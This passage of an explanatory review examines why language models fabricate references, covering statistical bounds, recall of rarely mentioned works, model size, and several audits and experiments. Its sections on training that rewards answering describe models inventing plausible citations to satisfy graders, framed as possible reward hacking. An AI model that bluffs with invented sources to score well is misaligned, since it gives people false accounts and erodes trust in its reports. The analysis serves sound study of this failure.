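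The proof also uses the Good–Turing estimate, which the statistician I. J. Good published in 1953. It predicts that the share of future observations that are of something new will roughly equal the share of past observations that were of something seen only once. Suppose a birdwatcher has logged 1,000 sightings, and 50 of them are of species she has seen only once. About 5% of her future sightings should be of species not yet on her list.

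Suppose a model trains on a million documents, each containing one true fact, and 200,000 of these facts appear in only one document. By the same estimate, about 20% of new documents will contain a fact that was not in the training text. A calibrated model must therefore give about 20% of its probability to statements that were not in that text. The model has no way to distinguish the true ones from the false ones, and the false ones are far more numerous, so nearly all of the 20% goes to false statements.

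Kalai and Vempala show that the following holds for at least 99% of possible training sets:

hallucination rate ≥ S/n − miscalibration − 300 × F/H − 7/√n

S is the number of facts that appear exactly once, n is the number of documents, F is the number of true facts and H is the number of plausible false ones. Miscalibration is how far the model is from being calibrated. For a perfectly calibrated model in the example, where F/H is close to zero, the rate is at least 20% − 0.7%, or 19.3%.

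The theorem assumes training text with no errors and at most one fact per document, and a model that writes without a prompt. In its simplest form, it also assumes that all unseen statements are equally likely to be true. Kalai and Vempala show that the bound is about as high as possible by constructing a calibrated model that hallucinates at a rate no higher than S/n. There is no statistical reason for a model to hallucinate facts that appear more than once in its training text. Post-training can reduce hallucination by making a model less calibrated, so the bound does not mean that chatbots must invent things.

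### Do references occur only once?

Kalai and Vempala do not think their theorem explains invented references. Authors and institutions want people to find their papers, so a paper's details usually appear in several places, except perhaps in the first day or so after publication. They suggest that limited model capacity may be the cause instead. This is a problem for the exposure view, since its best-known theorem does not seem to apply to references.

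The share of papers cited at most once is a poor test of their remark. It overstates how many papers appear only once in the training text, because papers are also mentioned outside citations. The bound also depends on these papers' share of all mentions, not their share of all papers. Suppose half the papers in a field of 100,000 appear exactly once in the training text and the other half appear 23 times on average. The papers that appear once then account for 50,000 of 1.2 million mentions, or 4.2%. The theorem would account for a fabrication rate of only about 4% in this field, while the lowest rate in Naser's audit was 11.4%.

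The calculation is different for requests for sources on a narrow topic. Suppose a topic has 40 papers, of which 30 are mentioned once and ten are mentioned three times. The 30 papers mentioned once account for half of the 60 mentions. By the same reasoning, a calibrated model that answered many such requests would invent about half of its references. Kalai and Vempala prove their main result for text written without a prompt, but they expect that prompts could make hallucination more likely. Their remark is therefore more convincing for references in general than for the obscure topics where people may most need help. Citation databases cannot settle this, because they show how many papers go uncited but not how often each paper's details occur in the training text.

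A larger gap between the theorem and real models is in how quickly the models learn. The calibrated model that Kalai and Vempala construct remembers every fact after seeing it once, but BLOOM's largest version still failed about three-quarters of questions with ten relevant documents, and Allen-Zhu and Li's models stored much less after 100 exposures than after 1,000. The theorem gives no reason to expect a model to invent a paper it has seen ten or fifty times, but current models may well do so because they learn slowly. The exposure view depends only on this slow learning, so it can hold even if hardly any paper appears just once.

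### Citation counts and GPT-4.1

Few studies have tested this view directly on references. In *Hallucinate or Memorize?*, Niimi (2025) asked OpenAI's GPT-4.1 for five recent papers on each of twenty topics in computer science and looked up the 100 references in Google Scholar. A shorter preprint, *Hallucinations in Bibliographic Recommendation* (2025), reports what appears to be the same study. The model had to reply in a fixed data format without comment, so although it could leave a field blank, it could not add that it had no suitable paper to suggest.

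Of the 100 references, 19 had titles that matched no existing paper. Niimi gave these a score of 0, references to real papers with some details wrong a 1, and entirely correct references a 2. The published averages imply that only 17 references were entirely correct.

Niimi first split the references at the median of 818 citations. The more-cited half averaged 1.245 and the less-cited half 0.725. But this comparison includes the 19 invented papers, which presumably counted as having no citations. Without them, the less-cited group would average about 1.16, so most of the difference seems to come from treating invented papers as little-cited ones.

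The better evidence comes from the 81 papers that exist. Niimi used a language model to measure how similar each reference was to the paper's true record, with 1 meaning a perfect match. Similarity rose with the logarithm of the paper's citation count (correlation 0.75). But a reference can score highly on this measure despite serious errors. One with invented coauthors and the wrong page numbers scored 0.80.

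Many references to papers with more than roughly 1,000 citations were almost word-for-word correct. The least-cited paper in this near-perfect group had 1,248 citations, and for one with more than 75,000, GPT-4.1 listed all twelve authors correctly. But the model gave a paper with 3,143 citations the wrong first author, year and venue. For another, with 2,613 citations, it got the title right but invented the list of authors. Niimi still counts this as a real paper, although Naboulsi's rules would probably classify it as a fabrication.

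Some errors may come from well-known papers that resemble one another. GPT-4.1 attributed "Generative Adversarial Nets: A Review and New Perspectives" to Ian Goodfellow and his coauthors. They wrote a famous paper on generative adversarial networks, a method for producing images, but not under that title. Their work first appeared in 2014 and again in 2020 under a slightly different title, and other researchers have published popular surveys with similar names. Niimi suggests that the model mixed up these records. If so, frequent exposure to similar works can cause errors.

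Some of the errors that Niimi attributes to weak memory may have come from the prompt, which asked for recent papers and included a sample record dated 2023. Niimi prints four faulty references to heavily cited papers, and in all four the model gave the year as 2023, although the real papers appeared between 2020 and 2022.

The sample is small and covers one model and one subject. The model also chose the papers, presumably ones it could recall. Their median citation count is 818, so they provide little evidence about works that hardly anyone cites. It would be fairer to take a random sample of papers and ask the model for each one.

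Citation counts are also an imperfect measure of exposure. Niimi collected them in October 2025, but GPT-4.1's training text ends in June 2024, so some of the citations came too late to affect the model. The counts also exclude mentions in course pages, blog posts and software manuals. In Li's test, citations only partly predicted which researchers models recognized. No researcher with fewer than 50 citations had a recognition rate above 15%, so having few citations seems to make recall very unlikely, but models also rarely recognized some highly cited researchers. Some of these were errors in the citation database, which had merged people with the same name.

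### Familiar and unfamiliar disorders

Linardon, Jarman and colleagues (2025), in *Influence of Topic Familiarity and Prompt Specificity on Citation Fabrication*, compared topics within one field instead of individual papers. In June 2025 they asked GPT-4o, an earlier OpenAI model, for two literature reviews on each of three mental disorders, one a general overview and the other a specialized review of digital treatments such as online therapy. They asked for at least 20 citations in each review and searched several databases for all 176 references.

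| Disorder | Fabricated, general overview | Fabricated, digital treatments | Fabricated, both reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Major depression | 1 of 35 (3%) | 3 of 33 (9%) | 4 of 68 (6%) |
| Binge eating disorder | 6 of 36 (17%) | 11 of 24 (46%) | 17 of 60 (28%) |
| Body dysmorphic disorder | 10 of 31 (32%) | 4 of 17 (24%) | 14 of 48 (29%) |

The fabrication rate was almost five times as high for the two less familiar disorders as for depression. Among the references to real works, 64% of those on depression had no errors, compared with 29% of those on body dysmorphic disorder, a preoccupation with imagined or slight flaws in one's appearance. Both results fit the exposure view, since all the references came from the same model.

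The study's evidence on narrow topics is less clear. Specialized reviews had a much higher fabrication rate than general ones for binge eating disorder but a lower one for body dysmorphic disorder. Linardon and colleagues ran each prompt only once, so either result could reflect one unusually good or bad answer.

The topics also differ in how many papers there are to cite. More than 100 trials have tested digital treatments for depression, compared with about a dozen for binge eating disorder and even fewer for body dysmorphic disorder. Even a model that remembers every paper may have difficulty meeting a request for at least 20 citations from a small literature. For body dysmorphic disorder, GPT-4o stopped at 17 references, short of the number requested, which may be why it invented fewer. For binge eating disorder, it gave 24, of which only 13 were real. Rare mentions may explain why it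 could not recall more real papers, but not why it invented the other 11.

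## The view that models invent references because training rewards an answer

A model may have no record of a work because its storage is limited or because the work was rarely mentioned in its training data. But that doesn't explain why it invents a reference when it could just as easily write "I don't know of any others."

The third view is that models invent references because training rewards giving an answer. If so, abstaining is a separate behavior from knowing. Two models that remember exactly the same works could fabricate references at very different rates, depending on what each does when it can't recall one.

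In May 2025, Kalai and colleagues asked three chatbots, none of which searched the web, for the title of Adam Kalai's doctoral dissertation. All three gave a wrong title and a wrong year. DeepSeek's model placed the dissertation at Harvard in 2005 and Meta's at MIT in 2007. The real one is *Probabilistic and on-line methods in machine learning* (Carnegie Mellon, 2001). The researchers also asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday, telling it to reply only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, none in the right season.

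### Why a base model seldom abstains

Kalai and colleagues treat pretraining and post-training separately. For pretraining, they begin with a task that is easier than writing: judging whether a given statement is valid. Half the test statements are valid ones from the same source as the training text, and half are random errors. A language model can do this job if we count a statement as accepted whenever the model gives it a probability above 1/E, where E is the number of plausible errors. They prove that:

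error rate when writing ≥ 2 × error rate when judging − V/E − miscalibration

V is the number of valid statements. If a person's birthday never appears in the training text, nothing in the text distinguishes the one right date from the 364 wrong ones. The model can judge whether a given date is right little better than by tossing a coin, so its error rate when judging is close to 1/2. A calibrated model that states such a birthday will therefore almost always get it wrong.

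This result extends Kalai and Vempala's earlier bound for facts seen once to cover questions from a user and training text that sometimes contains "I don't know". A calibrated model should abstain roughly as often as the writers of its training text did. This is presumably rare for references, because a writer who cannot find a source usually leaves it out without mentioning the failed search.

Post-training can change this. Kalai and colleagues point out that a program would never hallucinate if it used a fixed list of stored answers and a calculator, and returned "I don't know" for everything else. It would be a poor model of ordinary text, but that wouldn't matter to a user who wanted reliable references.

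### The guessing calculation

Kalai and colleagues compare chatbots to students taking an exam that awards one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or a blank. Let p be the chance that a guess is right. The expected scores are:

guess: p × 1 + (1 − p) × 0 = p

"I don't know": 0

Guessing is better whenever p is above zero, and no worse when p is exactly zero.

Suppose two models are tested on 100 questions. Both can answer 40 correctly without guessing, and on the other 60 a guess has a 5% chance of being right. A model that abstains on those 60 scores 40 and makes no false statements. A model that guesses scores 43 on average, with 57 false statements. The guessing model ranks first by score, so a developer who selects for score will keep it.

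A penalty for wrong answers changes the result. If a wrong answer costs k points, the expected score for a guess is:

p − k × (1 − p)

The expected score for answering is above zero, the score for abstaining, only if p is greater than k/(1 + k). To make guessing worthwhile only above some confidence t, the examiner sets k = t/(1 − t). The table gives the expected score at different levels of confidence.

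| Chance of being right | No penalty | Penalty of 1 (t = 50%) | Penalty of 3 (t = 75%) | Penalty of 9 (t = 90%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.05 | −0.90 | −2.80 | −8.50 |
| 60% | 0.60 | 0.20 | −0.60 | −3.00 |
| 80% | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.20 | −1.00 |
| 95% | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.50 |

For t = 75%, Kalai and colleagues state a penalty of 2, but their formula gives 3. With a penalty of 1, the guessing model in the example would score 43 − 57 = −14, while the abstaining model would still score 40.

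Some human exams, including earlier versions of the American SAT, have used such penalties, but most tests of language models do not. Kalai and colleagues looked at ten widely used benchmarks and found that nine give no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, grades on a scale of one to ten and, judging by its guidelines, may score an admission of ignorance lower than a fair answer with invented details. Kalai and colleagues want the established benchmarks to state a penalty in each question's instructions. They expect little from extra tests for hallucination, because a model that gains on one of those by abstaining would lose on all the others.

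### Does this apply to references?

The exam argument is weaker for references than for the multiple-choice tests among these benchmarks. A blind guess among four options is right a quarter of the time, but an invented reference almost never matches a real work, so inventing one would earn almost no credit from a grader who looked it up.

The incentive is much greater if the grader doesn't look. Suppose a grader checks a share c of references, awards one point for any reference that is real or unchecked, and deducts k points for each invention it catches. An invented reference then earns on average:

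(1 − c) − c × k

This is positive unless c exceeds 1/(1 + k). With a penalty of 1, the grader has to check more than half of all references for abstaining to be the better policy. If the grader checks one in ten, an invented reference earns 0.8 points on average, nearly as much as a real one. Checking takes time, so human raters may well skip it when they compare two answers. Kalai and colleagues also note that several benchmarks use language models as graders, and that these graders sometimes mark a bluff as correct.

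Naboulsi describes this possibility as reward hacking, in which a model scores well on a stand-in for the real goal while doing worse at the real goal. Here the stand-in is an answer that looks well sourced. The calculations show that such training would favor invention, but they cannot establish that it caused models to invent references. Kalai and colleagues report no experiment in which they changed the scoring and measured the effect on a model.

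### An experiment with twelve models and four prompts

Naboulsi tested whether fabrication follows the predictions of the reward-hacking account, and publicly registered the hypotheses and analysis plan before collecting any answers. The test's 900 questions are split equally among well-known works, works with only 2 to 49 citations, and works that do not exist. Each group is divided equally among US federal court cases, academic papers and medical papers. Naboulsi searched four databases to make sure that no work similar to the nonexistent ones existed.

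The models were twelve checkpoints, or saved versions, from three lines of open models. Two lines started from Meta's Llama 3.1, with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters, and used the same post-training recipe, Tülu 3. The third was OLMo-2, with 13 billion parameters. Each line supplied four checkpoints: the base model, one saved after supervised fine-tuning (learning to imitate example answers), one saved after preference optimization (learning to favor the answers that evaluators preferred), and the final release.

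Every model answered every question under four prompts. The first was the question alone. The second also asked for at least two academic citations. The third told the model to say when it wasn't certain that a source existed, and said that uncertainty was better than a wrong citation. The fourth asked for at least three substantive paragraphs and did not mention sources. The models gave 43,200 answers containing 40,840 citations. Naboulsi checked the citations against databases and with a language model that could search the web.

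The table shows the estimated probability that an answer contains at least one fabricated citation. Naboulsi had also meant to count real works cited for claims they do not support, but the checking model never flagged any.

| | Bare question | Request for citations | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Post-trained models | 34.2% | 73.7% | +39.5 points |
| Base models | 9.0% | 0.8% | −8.3 points |

These two changes differ by 47.8 points, and by more than 40 in each of the three subjects. Length accounts for only part of the increase in post-trained models. When the prompt asked for a long answer instead of citations, the estimate for those models was 45%.

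The figure for base models is low because they mostly stopped citing anything when asked for citations, not because they cited more accurately. Not all base models reacted this way. Naboulsi later added three checkpoints, including the base version of Qwen2.5, a 72-billion-parameter model from the Chinese company Alibaba. Its observed rate rose from 47.8% to 71.7% when the prompt asked for citations, much as in post-trained models, and Naboulsi could not explain why. Across all fifteen checkpoints, the estimate for post-trained models still rose from 35.2% to 74.9%, while the estimate for base models hardly changed (11.9% to 10.1%).

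### More citing, or worse citing?

Post-training could raise these figures by making models cite more often or by making their citations less reliable. We can roughly separate the two effects using Naboulsi's published counts. The last two columns below show the share of answers with citations that had a fabricated one, excluding answers whose citations nobody could verify. All figures combine the four prompts.

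| Model line | Answers that cite anything: base | Final | Answers with a fabricated citation: base | Final | Share of citing answers with a fabricated citation: base | Final |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 21.3% | 80.3% | 9.4% | 52.8% | 44% | 66% |
| OLMo-2, 13 billion | 5.3% | 76.3% | 3.3% | 48.9% | 64% | 64% |
| Llama 3.1, 70 billion | 18.7% | 84.2% | 9.0% | 40.7% | 49% | 48% |

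In two of the three lines, an answer with citations was about as likely to contain a fabricated one after post-training as before, but the models cited sources four to fourteen times as often. This fits the view that post-training teaches a model to answer without giving it the knowledge to answer correctly. The comparison is rough, because the base models may have cited sources mainly on questions where they could recall something.

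The two Llama lines differ in size but share a post-training recipe. The final model with 70 billion parameters fabricated references in 40.7% of its answers, 12 percentage points less than the final model with 8 billion. It gave citations slightly more often, so the improvement came entirely from citing more accurately, as the storage and exposure views would predict. This is a single pair of models, and the study was not designed to test the effect of size.

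The timing of the increase fits poorly with a strict version of the reward view. In each line, 60–68% of the rise from base to final model had occurred by the end of supervised fine-tuning, when the model was copying examples and nobody was rating its answers. Preference optimization added another 12 to 16 points, and the last stage added almost nothing. Reward is only one way training can favor an answer. Copying can also teach a model to invent references, because if the answers in its examples always come with sources, it has no examples of abstention to imitate.

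### Reasons for caution about the experiment

Contrary to Naboulsi's prediction, post-training did not increase fabrication most on obscure works, where a citation exists but the model is unlikely to remember it. With each stage of post-training, the odds of fabrication on obscure works rose 1.09 times as much as on well-known ones (95% confidence interval 0.98 to 1.21). The experiment had only a 73% chance of detecting an effect of the expected size, so this result alone would be weak evidence. With fifteen checkpoints, the chance was 83% and the ratio was 0.93 (0.86 to 1.01), slightly in the opposite direction.

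Instruction-following could also explain the main result. When a prompt asks for two citations, post-trained models supply two, whether or not they remember any. There is some evidence for this in the questions about well-known works, where fabrication rose from 16.2% to 44.9% across base and post-trained models combined when the prompt asked for citations. A model that remembered one famous paper may have invented another to reach the requested number. Naboulsi concludes that reward hacking is possible but unproven, and that proof would require changing the reward during training.

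Naboulsi also tested which features of citations a careless evaluator might reward. A simple program scored answers only on how many citations they had, whether the citations were in a standard format, and whether the listed authors and venues looked plausible. It scored the final OLMo-2 model's answer above the base version's in 86% of pairs. When both answers had the same number of citations, this fell to 52%, close to chance. An evaluator who counts sources without checking them would therefore favor the model that fabricates more. It is unknown whether any developer's reward worked this way.

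The absolute rates are uncertain. Only Naboulsi checked the automatic verdicts by hand, in a sample of 150 citations. Of the citations that the checking model labeled fabricated, 80% were fabricated, and the model found 78% of the fabricated citations that Naboulsi had identified. The original plan was also to accept every citation that the databases appeared to confirm, but 8 of 20 such citations in the sample were false. The figures above include a correction for this. Without it, the rise in post-trained models is smaller but still large, from 31.7% to 57.2%. The models were all open and had at most 72 billion parameters, so the results may not hold for the closed models that most people use.

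### Permission to abstain

The prompt that told models to admit uncertainty may be the best evidence that abstention is separate from knowledge. It changed nothing in the models' parameters, yet the share of answers with any citation fell from 67.7% to 31.9%. These are the observed shares of answers with a fabricated citation, again with base and post-trained models combined:

| Works asked about | Bare question | Permission to abstain |
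|---|---|---|
| Well-known | 16.2% | 11.4% |
| Obscure | 29.4% | 8.2% |
| Non-existent | 55.0% | 13.9% |

Fabrication fell by about three-quarters for obscure and non-existent works and by less than a third for well-known ones. If the models had cited less often at random, the proportions should have been similar. They apparently had some usable information about what they could not recall, but did not use it until instructed to. The effect varied considerably between models, and DeepSeek-V3's three false birthdays show that such an instruction can fail completely.

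Naboulsi also looked for this information inside the final Tülu 3 model with 8 billion parameters. A simple classifier was trained to distinguish real from fabricated citations based on the model's internal activity as it processed them. Given one real and one fabricated citation from questions it hadn't seen, the classifier ranked them correctly 89% of the time. A classifier trained on general true and false statements did no better than chance, so the signal seems to be specific to citations. Developers could use this signal in post-training to teach the model to abstain, though the result does not show that the model recognizes a citation as false in any fuller sense.

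### Larger models know more but do not always hold back

Before these experiments, Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues (2024) compared several model families in *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable*. They found that earlier models often avoided questions, while larger models with more post-training more often gave plausible but wrong answers. Developers tended to increase size and post-training together, so the trend is weak evidence about the effect of size alone, and the models studied are now several generations old.

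Newer evidence comes from *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025), a test of factual recall by Artificial Analysis, a company that evaluates AI models. It has 6,000 questions on 42 topics in fields such as law, health and software engineering. The net score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, and abstentions count as zero. This is the same scoring as the exam with a penalty of 1, where a model should answer only if it is more than 50% confident.

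When the test launched, Artificial Analysis (2025) reported that Anthropic's models led on net score because they gave few false answers, while OpenAI's and xAI's did well mainly because they answered more questions correctly. xAI's Grok 4 had the highest accuracy, which Artificial Analysis tentatively linked to its size of three trillion parameters.

Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, the October 2026 edition, reports two relevant rates. Accuracy is the share of all questions that a model answers correctly. The hallucination rate is the share of the remaining questions that it answers wrongly, rather than partially or not at all. Claude Fable 5.1 has the highest accuracy, and Google's Gemini 4 Carbon has the highest net score. Some of the figures below are calculated from the published ones, so they are approximate.

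| | Claude Fable 5.1 | Gemini 4 Carbon |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 68% | 59% |
| Wrong | 22% | 5% |
| Partial answer or none | 10% | 37% |
| Net score | 46 | 54 |
| Hallucination rate | 69% | 11% |
| Share of its right and wrong answers that are right | 76% | 93% |

Fable 5.1 knows more than Carbon, but on the questions it fails to answer correctly, it gives a wrong answer about two-thirds of the time, compared with about one time in nine for Carbon. Three-quarters of Fable 5.1's right and wrong answers are right, so a high hallucination rate doesn't mean that a model guesses blindly. Even with a penalty of 1 for each wrong answer, Fable 5.1 gains overall by answering. It would gain more if it could identify and withhold its weakest answers.

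Neither company publishes the size of these models, so comparing them cannot show the effect of size. A very small model can have a low hallucination rate. In August 2026, before the current edition, Artificial Analysis listed the lowest rate, 1%, for MiniCPM5-1B, whose name indicates about a billion parameters. A model can reach that rate by declining to answer nearly every question, so the rate is informative only alongside accuracy. The questions also ask for single facts, and a model that declines to answer them may still include invented papers in a reading list.

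These results are evidence against a pessimistic version of the reward view, in which common benchmarks prevent developers from training a model to abstain while keeping it competitive. Google evidently trained a leading model to abstain while most tests still gave no credit for it. The results also support the more basic claim that knowledge alone does not determine how often a model makes things up.

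### The reply from the storage view

Defenders of the storage view can answer that a larger memory removes the need to guess, whatever the training rewarded, because the model already has the record. In the guessing calculation, maximizing the score conflicts with avoiding false statements only when p is low. As p approaches 1, an honest model and one that maximizes its score both answer.

A small calculation shows how the two causes combine. Let u be the share of requests for which a model cannot recall a suitable work, and g the share of those for which it invents one instead of abstaining. If it gives a real reference whenever it can, then:

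fabrication rate = u × g / (1 − u + u × g)

| Requests the model cannot meet (u) | Rate if it invents in 90% of those cases | Rate if it invents in 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 57% | 13% |
| 30% | 28% | 4% |
| 10% | 9% | 1% |

More knowledge and more abstention both lower the rate, but knowledge is more useful to the person asking. In the top row, the model gives 40 real references per 100 requests whether it bluffs or abstains. In the bottom row, where the model has learned more, it gives 90. Training a model to abstain removes false references without adding real ones, so the storage camp can reasonably regard more knowledge as the better remedy where it is available.

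No model can have a record of a work that doesn't exist. When given only the question, the models in Naboulsi's study fabricated citations in 55% of their answers about such works.

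## Do larger models fabricate fewer references?

When researchers compare models from the same family, the larger ones almost always fabricate a smaller share of their references. Newer models don't always fabricate less than older ones, and many published comparisons use models that differ in both size and age. Developers usually change the training text and post-training as well as the size when they release a new model, and they often don't publish the size.

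### From GPT-3.5 to GPT-4

The best-known early study, Walters and Wilder's *Fabrication and errors in the bibliographic citations generated by ChatGPT* (2023), compared two generations of ChatGPT. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 each wrote short papers on 42 topics typical of first-year college essays, such as the purpose of Stonehenge, and each paper had to cite at least five scholarly sources. The researchers then searched for all 636 references in databases, library catalogs and publishers' websites. They counted a reference as real if a work with nearly the same title and authors existed, and treated a wrong journal or year as an error rather than a fabrication.

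| | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| References given | 222 | 414 |
| Fabricated, all works | 55% | 18% |
| Fabricated, journal articles | 73% | 18% |
| Fabricated, book chapters | 70% | 70% |
| Real works cited with a substantive error | 43% | 24% |
| Real works cited with the wrong date | 22% | 16% |
| Real articles and chapters with a wrong volume, issue or page number | 34% | 13% |

GPT-4 gave about eight real references per paper, compared with between two and three for GPT-3.5, so its lower fabrication rate did not come from citing less. The rate for book chapters did not improve, though the papers cited only 33 chapters in total.

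The result shows a large gain between generations but not its cause. OpenAI has never published the size of GPT-4, and the two models also differ in training text and post-training.

The gain also depended on the task. In *This Reference Does Not Exist*, Byun, Vasicek and Seppi (2024) gave three OpenAI models the titles and abstracts of 20 recent computer science papers and asked for ten suitable citations. When the models only had to list citations, 42% of GPT-3.5's titles and 66% of GPT-4's were real, but these figures fell to 22% and 38% when the models had to rewrite a passage of discussion to include citations. For the papers on language processing, GPT-3.5 did better than GPT-4 on the rewriting task (51% against 26%).

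### Naser's ten models

Naser's audit includes both kinds of comparison. He asked ten models without search about 101 topics. The "seminal" wording asked for the most important and influential papers, and the "recent" wording asked for the most significant advances from 2020 to 2025. He ran each prompt three times and told the models to list at least eight papers but to cite only those they were confident existed. The audit covers 69,557 references, and fabrication rates ranged from 11.4% for GPT-5-mini to 56.8% for Claude Haiku 4.5.

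The table shows the pairs Naser compares. His main rule counts a reference as fabricated unless it closely matches a database record. A looser rule also accepts near-matches.

| Comparison | Main rule | Looser rule |
|---|---|---|
| Larger sibling: GPT-5-nano to GPT-5-mini | 23.3% to 11.4% | 17.8% to 9.3% |
| Larger sibling: Llama 4 Scout to Llama 4 Maverick | 49.4% to 33.5% | 18.0% to 11.8% |
| Newer model: GPT-4o-mini to GPT-5-mini | 45.3% to 11.4% | 16.7% to 9.3% |
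| Newer model: Claude Haiku 3.5 to Claude Haiku 4.5 | 48.8% to 56.8% | 19.2% to 22.8% |

The larger model did better in both families. OpenAI's newer model did much better than its predecessor, while Anthropic's did worse. Haiku 4.5 gave about as many fabricated references as its predecessor (3,885 against 3,781), but a quarter fewer real ones. Naser suggests that Anthropic may have made the model more cautious in ways that did not carry over to citations, trained it on less academic text, or not tested its citations during development. His data are not enough to tell which explanation is right.

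The looser rule, which counts near-matches as real, is probably closer to the truth. Naser had a model with web search check 75 of the near-matches, and 71 were real works. The looser rule lowers the overall fabrication rate from 42% to about 17%. In his other sample, of 75 references that failed even the looser rule, eight were also real. The absolute rates under the main rule are therefore much too high, but all four comparisons go in the same direction under both rules.

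### References from memory and references from a list

A more serious problem is that the audit's fabrication rates don't all cover the same references. Naser reports a rate of 74.1% for recent works and 55.0% for seminal ones, and every model did worse on recent works. But both figures are higher than the overall rate of 42%, which would have to lie between them if they covered all the references.

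The likely explanation is a task that Naser describes in his appendix, in which models received a list of candidate papers and picked the five most relevant. His totals imply that each model did this 606 times:

1,515 responses per model − 606 from memory − 303 controls = 606 from a list

If each model picked five references each time, it would copy 3,030 from a list of presumably real papers, for a total of 30,300 across all models. If the overall rate includes these picks but the rates for recent and seminal works do not, the overall rate would naturally be lower than both.

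Naser doesn't state this, and the numbers still don't quite reconcile. Without the picks, 39,257 references remain. The 29,028 he labels fabricated would be 74% of those, as high as the rate for recent works alone. Either his matching rejected some picks, or the models made fewer than the prompt requested.

The GPT-5 models are the most affected. GPT-5-mini gave only 3,555 references, so as few as 525 may have come from memory, which is less than one for each request to list at least eight. For GPT-5-nano, the figure may be as low as 263. The two models also shared far more titles with each other than most pairs did, which is consistent with both having mostly picked from the same lists. GPT-5-mini's rate of 11.4% may therefore reflect its ability to copy from a list more than its memory, and the same doubt applies to its lead over GPT-5-nano and GPT-4o-mini.

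The Llama 4 comparison holds despite this problem. If every reference picked from a list was real, Scout fabricated about 75% of the references it gave from memory and Maverick about 53%, which widens the gap from 16 percentage points to 21.

The audit's control condition is also weaker than it seems, because its prompt told the models not to cite anything. None of the 3,030 control responses contained a reference, but this shows only that the models followed this instruction. It does not support Naser's conclusion that models fabricate references only when someone requests them. In Naboulsi's experiment, post-trained models fabricated citations in about a third of their answers to questions that did not ask for citations.

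### Siblings in other tests

Topaz and colleagues also tested models of different sizes from the same developers, without search. Each developer's smallest model gave the fewest verifiable references, meaning real papers with a working identifier. Llama 4 Scout gave a verifiable reference in 2.2% of its responses and the larger Maverick in 36.5%, so two audits with different prompts and subjects agree on this pair. The share was 13.1% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and 34.6% for the larger Gemini 2.5 Pro. Among Alibaba's Qwen3 models, it rose from 0.9% at 8 billion parameters to 12.9% at 235 billion. Topaz and colleagues caution that these patterns do not isolate the effect of size.

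*Predictable Confabulations* (Smith, Shock and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to isolating the effect of model size. The researchers asked for ten references on each of 24 topics, from broad subjects with millions of publications to narrow ones with fewer than 50. Their main analysis covers 16 models from four families (Llama, Gemma, Qwen and Mistral), with 1 billion to 405 billion parameters. The prompt allowed no commentary, and the models supplied 97% of the references requested, so the larger ones had little opportunity to improve their scores by declining or giving shorter lists.

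Each reference received a score between 0 and 1. Fields that match the real record add to the score, fields that contradict it subtract, and missing fields do not count. A reference with the right title, authors and venue, the wrong year and no identifier scores 0.6. Smith and colleagues then fitted the average score to an S-shaped curve:

quality = σ(α log₁₀ P + β log₁₀ S + γ)

P is the number of parameters, S is the number of publications on the topic, and α, β and γ are constants. The function σ turns any number into one between 0 and 1. It is steepest in the middle and flattens toward both ends.

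Size and topic together explained 60% of the variation in scores across the 16 models, and 74–94% within single families. In the Llama, Gemma and Mistral families, each tenfold increase in size raised the score by 0.22 to 0.24. The rise was steeper for Qwen3 (0.37), partly because its smallest model scored close to zero. A tenfold increase in the number of publications on a topic raised the score by only about 0.08. On these figures, making a model ten times larger helps roughly as much as asking about a topic with several hundred times as many publications.

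The shape of the curve may also explain why larger models fabricate less but don't stop entirely. Suppose α is 0.9, which gives a slope of about 0.22 at the steepest point, and a model scores 0.50 on some topic. The curve predicts a score of 0.71 for a model ten times larger and 0.86 for one a hundred times larger. Each tenfold increase in size closes about half of the remaining gap to a perfect score, or slightly less.

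A model can raise its score by getting more years and venues right, so these scores are not fabrication rates. They cover only three to six models per family. The models chose which works to cite, so their scores probably reflect the best-known works on each topic. Even so, the same pattern appears in four families from different developers.

Size seems to help less when a user asks about something that doesn't exist. *Refusing the Impossible* (2026), a test of invented facts in programming, includes two OpenAI gpt-oss models that share a training recipe and differ mainly in size. The larger one accepted plausible but nonexistent names, such as those of software packages, in 80% of cases, and the smaller one in 79%. The test does not involve references, but a larger memory is as little help with an invented paper title as with an invented package name.

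### Comparisons across developers

Xu and colleagues tested 13 models, each from a different developer, so their audit can't compare larger and smaller models from the same family. Fabrication rates ranged from 14.2% for DeepSeek-V3.1 to 94.9% for Tencent's Hunyuan-A13B. Some of the smallest models did badly, including one from ByteDance with 7 billion parameters (78.6%), but so did some of the best-known commercial models, with rates of 50.9% for GPT-5, 59.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 80.0% for xAI's Grok 4 Fast.

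Part of this comes from the prompt rather than from memory. Xu and colleagues required an exact number of references and forbade an empty answer, so a model could not abstain without breaking the instructions. Grok 4 Fast fabricated all of its references on artificial intelligence, and the researchers found that it had assembled most of them from example papers in the prompt.

This audit and Naser's are too different for their rates to be evidence about the effect of model size, even though GPT-5's fabrication rate in one is more than four times that of the smaller GPT-5-mini in the other.

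In *Do Deployment Constraints Make LLMs Hallucinate Citations?*, Zhao, Tang and Qian (2026) asked the same four models for evidence on 144 questions, using five different prompts, and counted the references that closely matched a database record. The table shows the share that matched under three of those prompts. The date window usually covered about five years and always ended in 2025. The survey prompt asked for eight references instead of five, sorted by approach.

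| | Plain request | Date window | Survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet | 38.1% | 11.9% | 47.5% |
| GPT-4o | 23.5% | 1.9% | 20.3% |
| Qwen 2.5, 14 billion parameters | 9.0% | 1.4% | 2.0% |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion parameters | 6.8% | 1.1% | 3.8% |

Claude Sonnet and GPT-4o, presumably the larger models, did much better than the small models on the plain request. When the request set a date window, GPT-4o did hardly better than the small models, although nearly all its references carried dates inside the window. The larger models' advantage is far smaller for recent works. Xu and colleagues also found that fabrication rates rose with the date on the reference, from 27.6% for works dated 2000 to 98.8% for works dated 2025.

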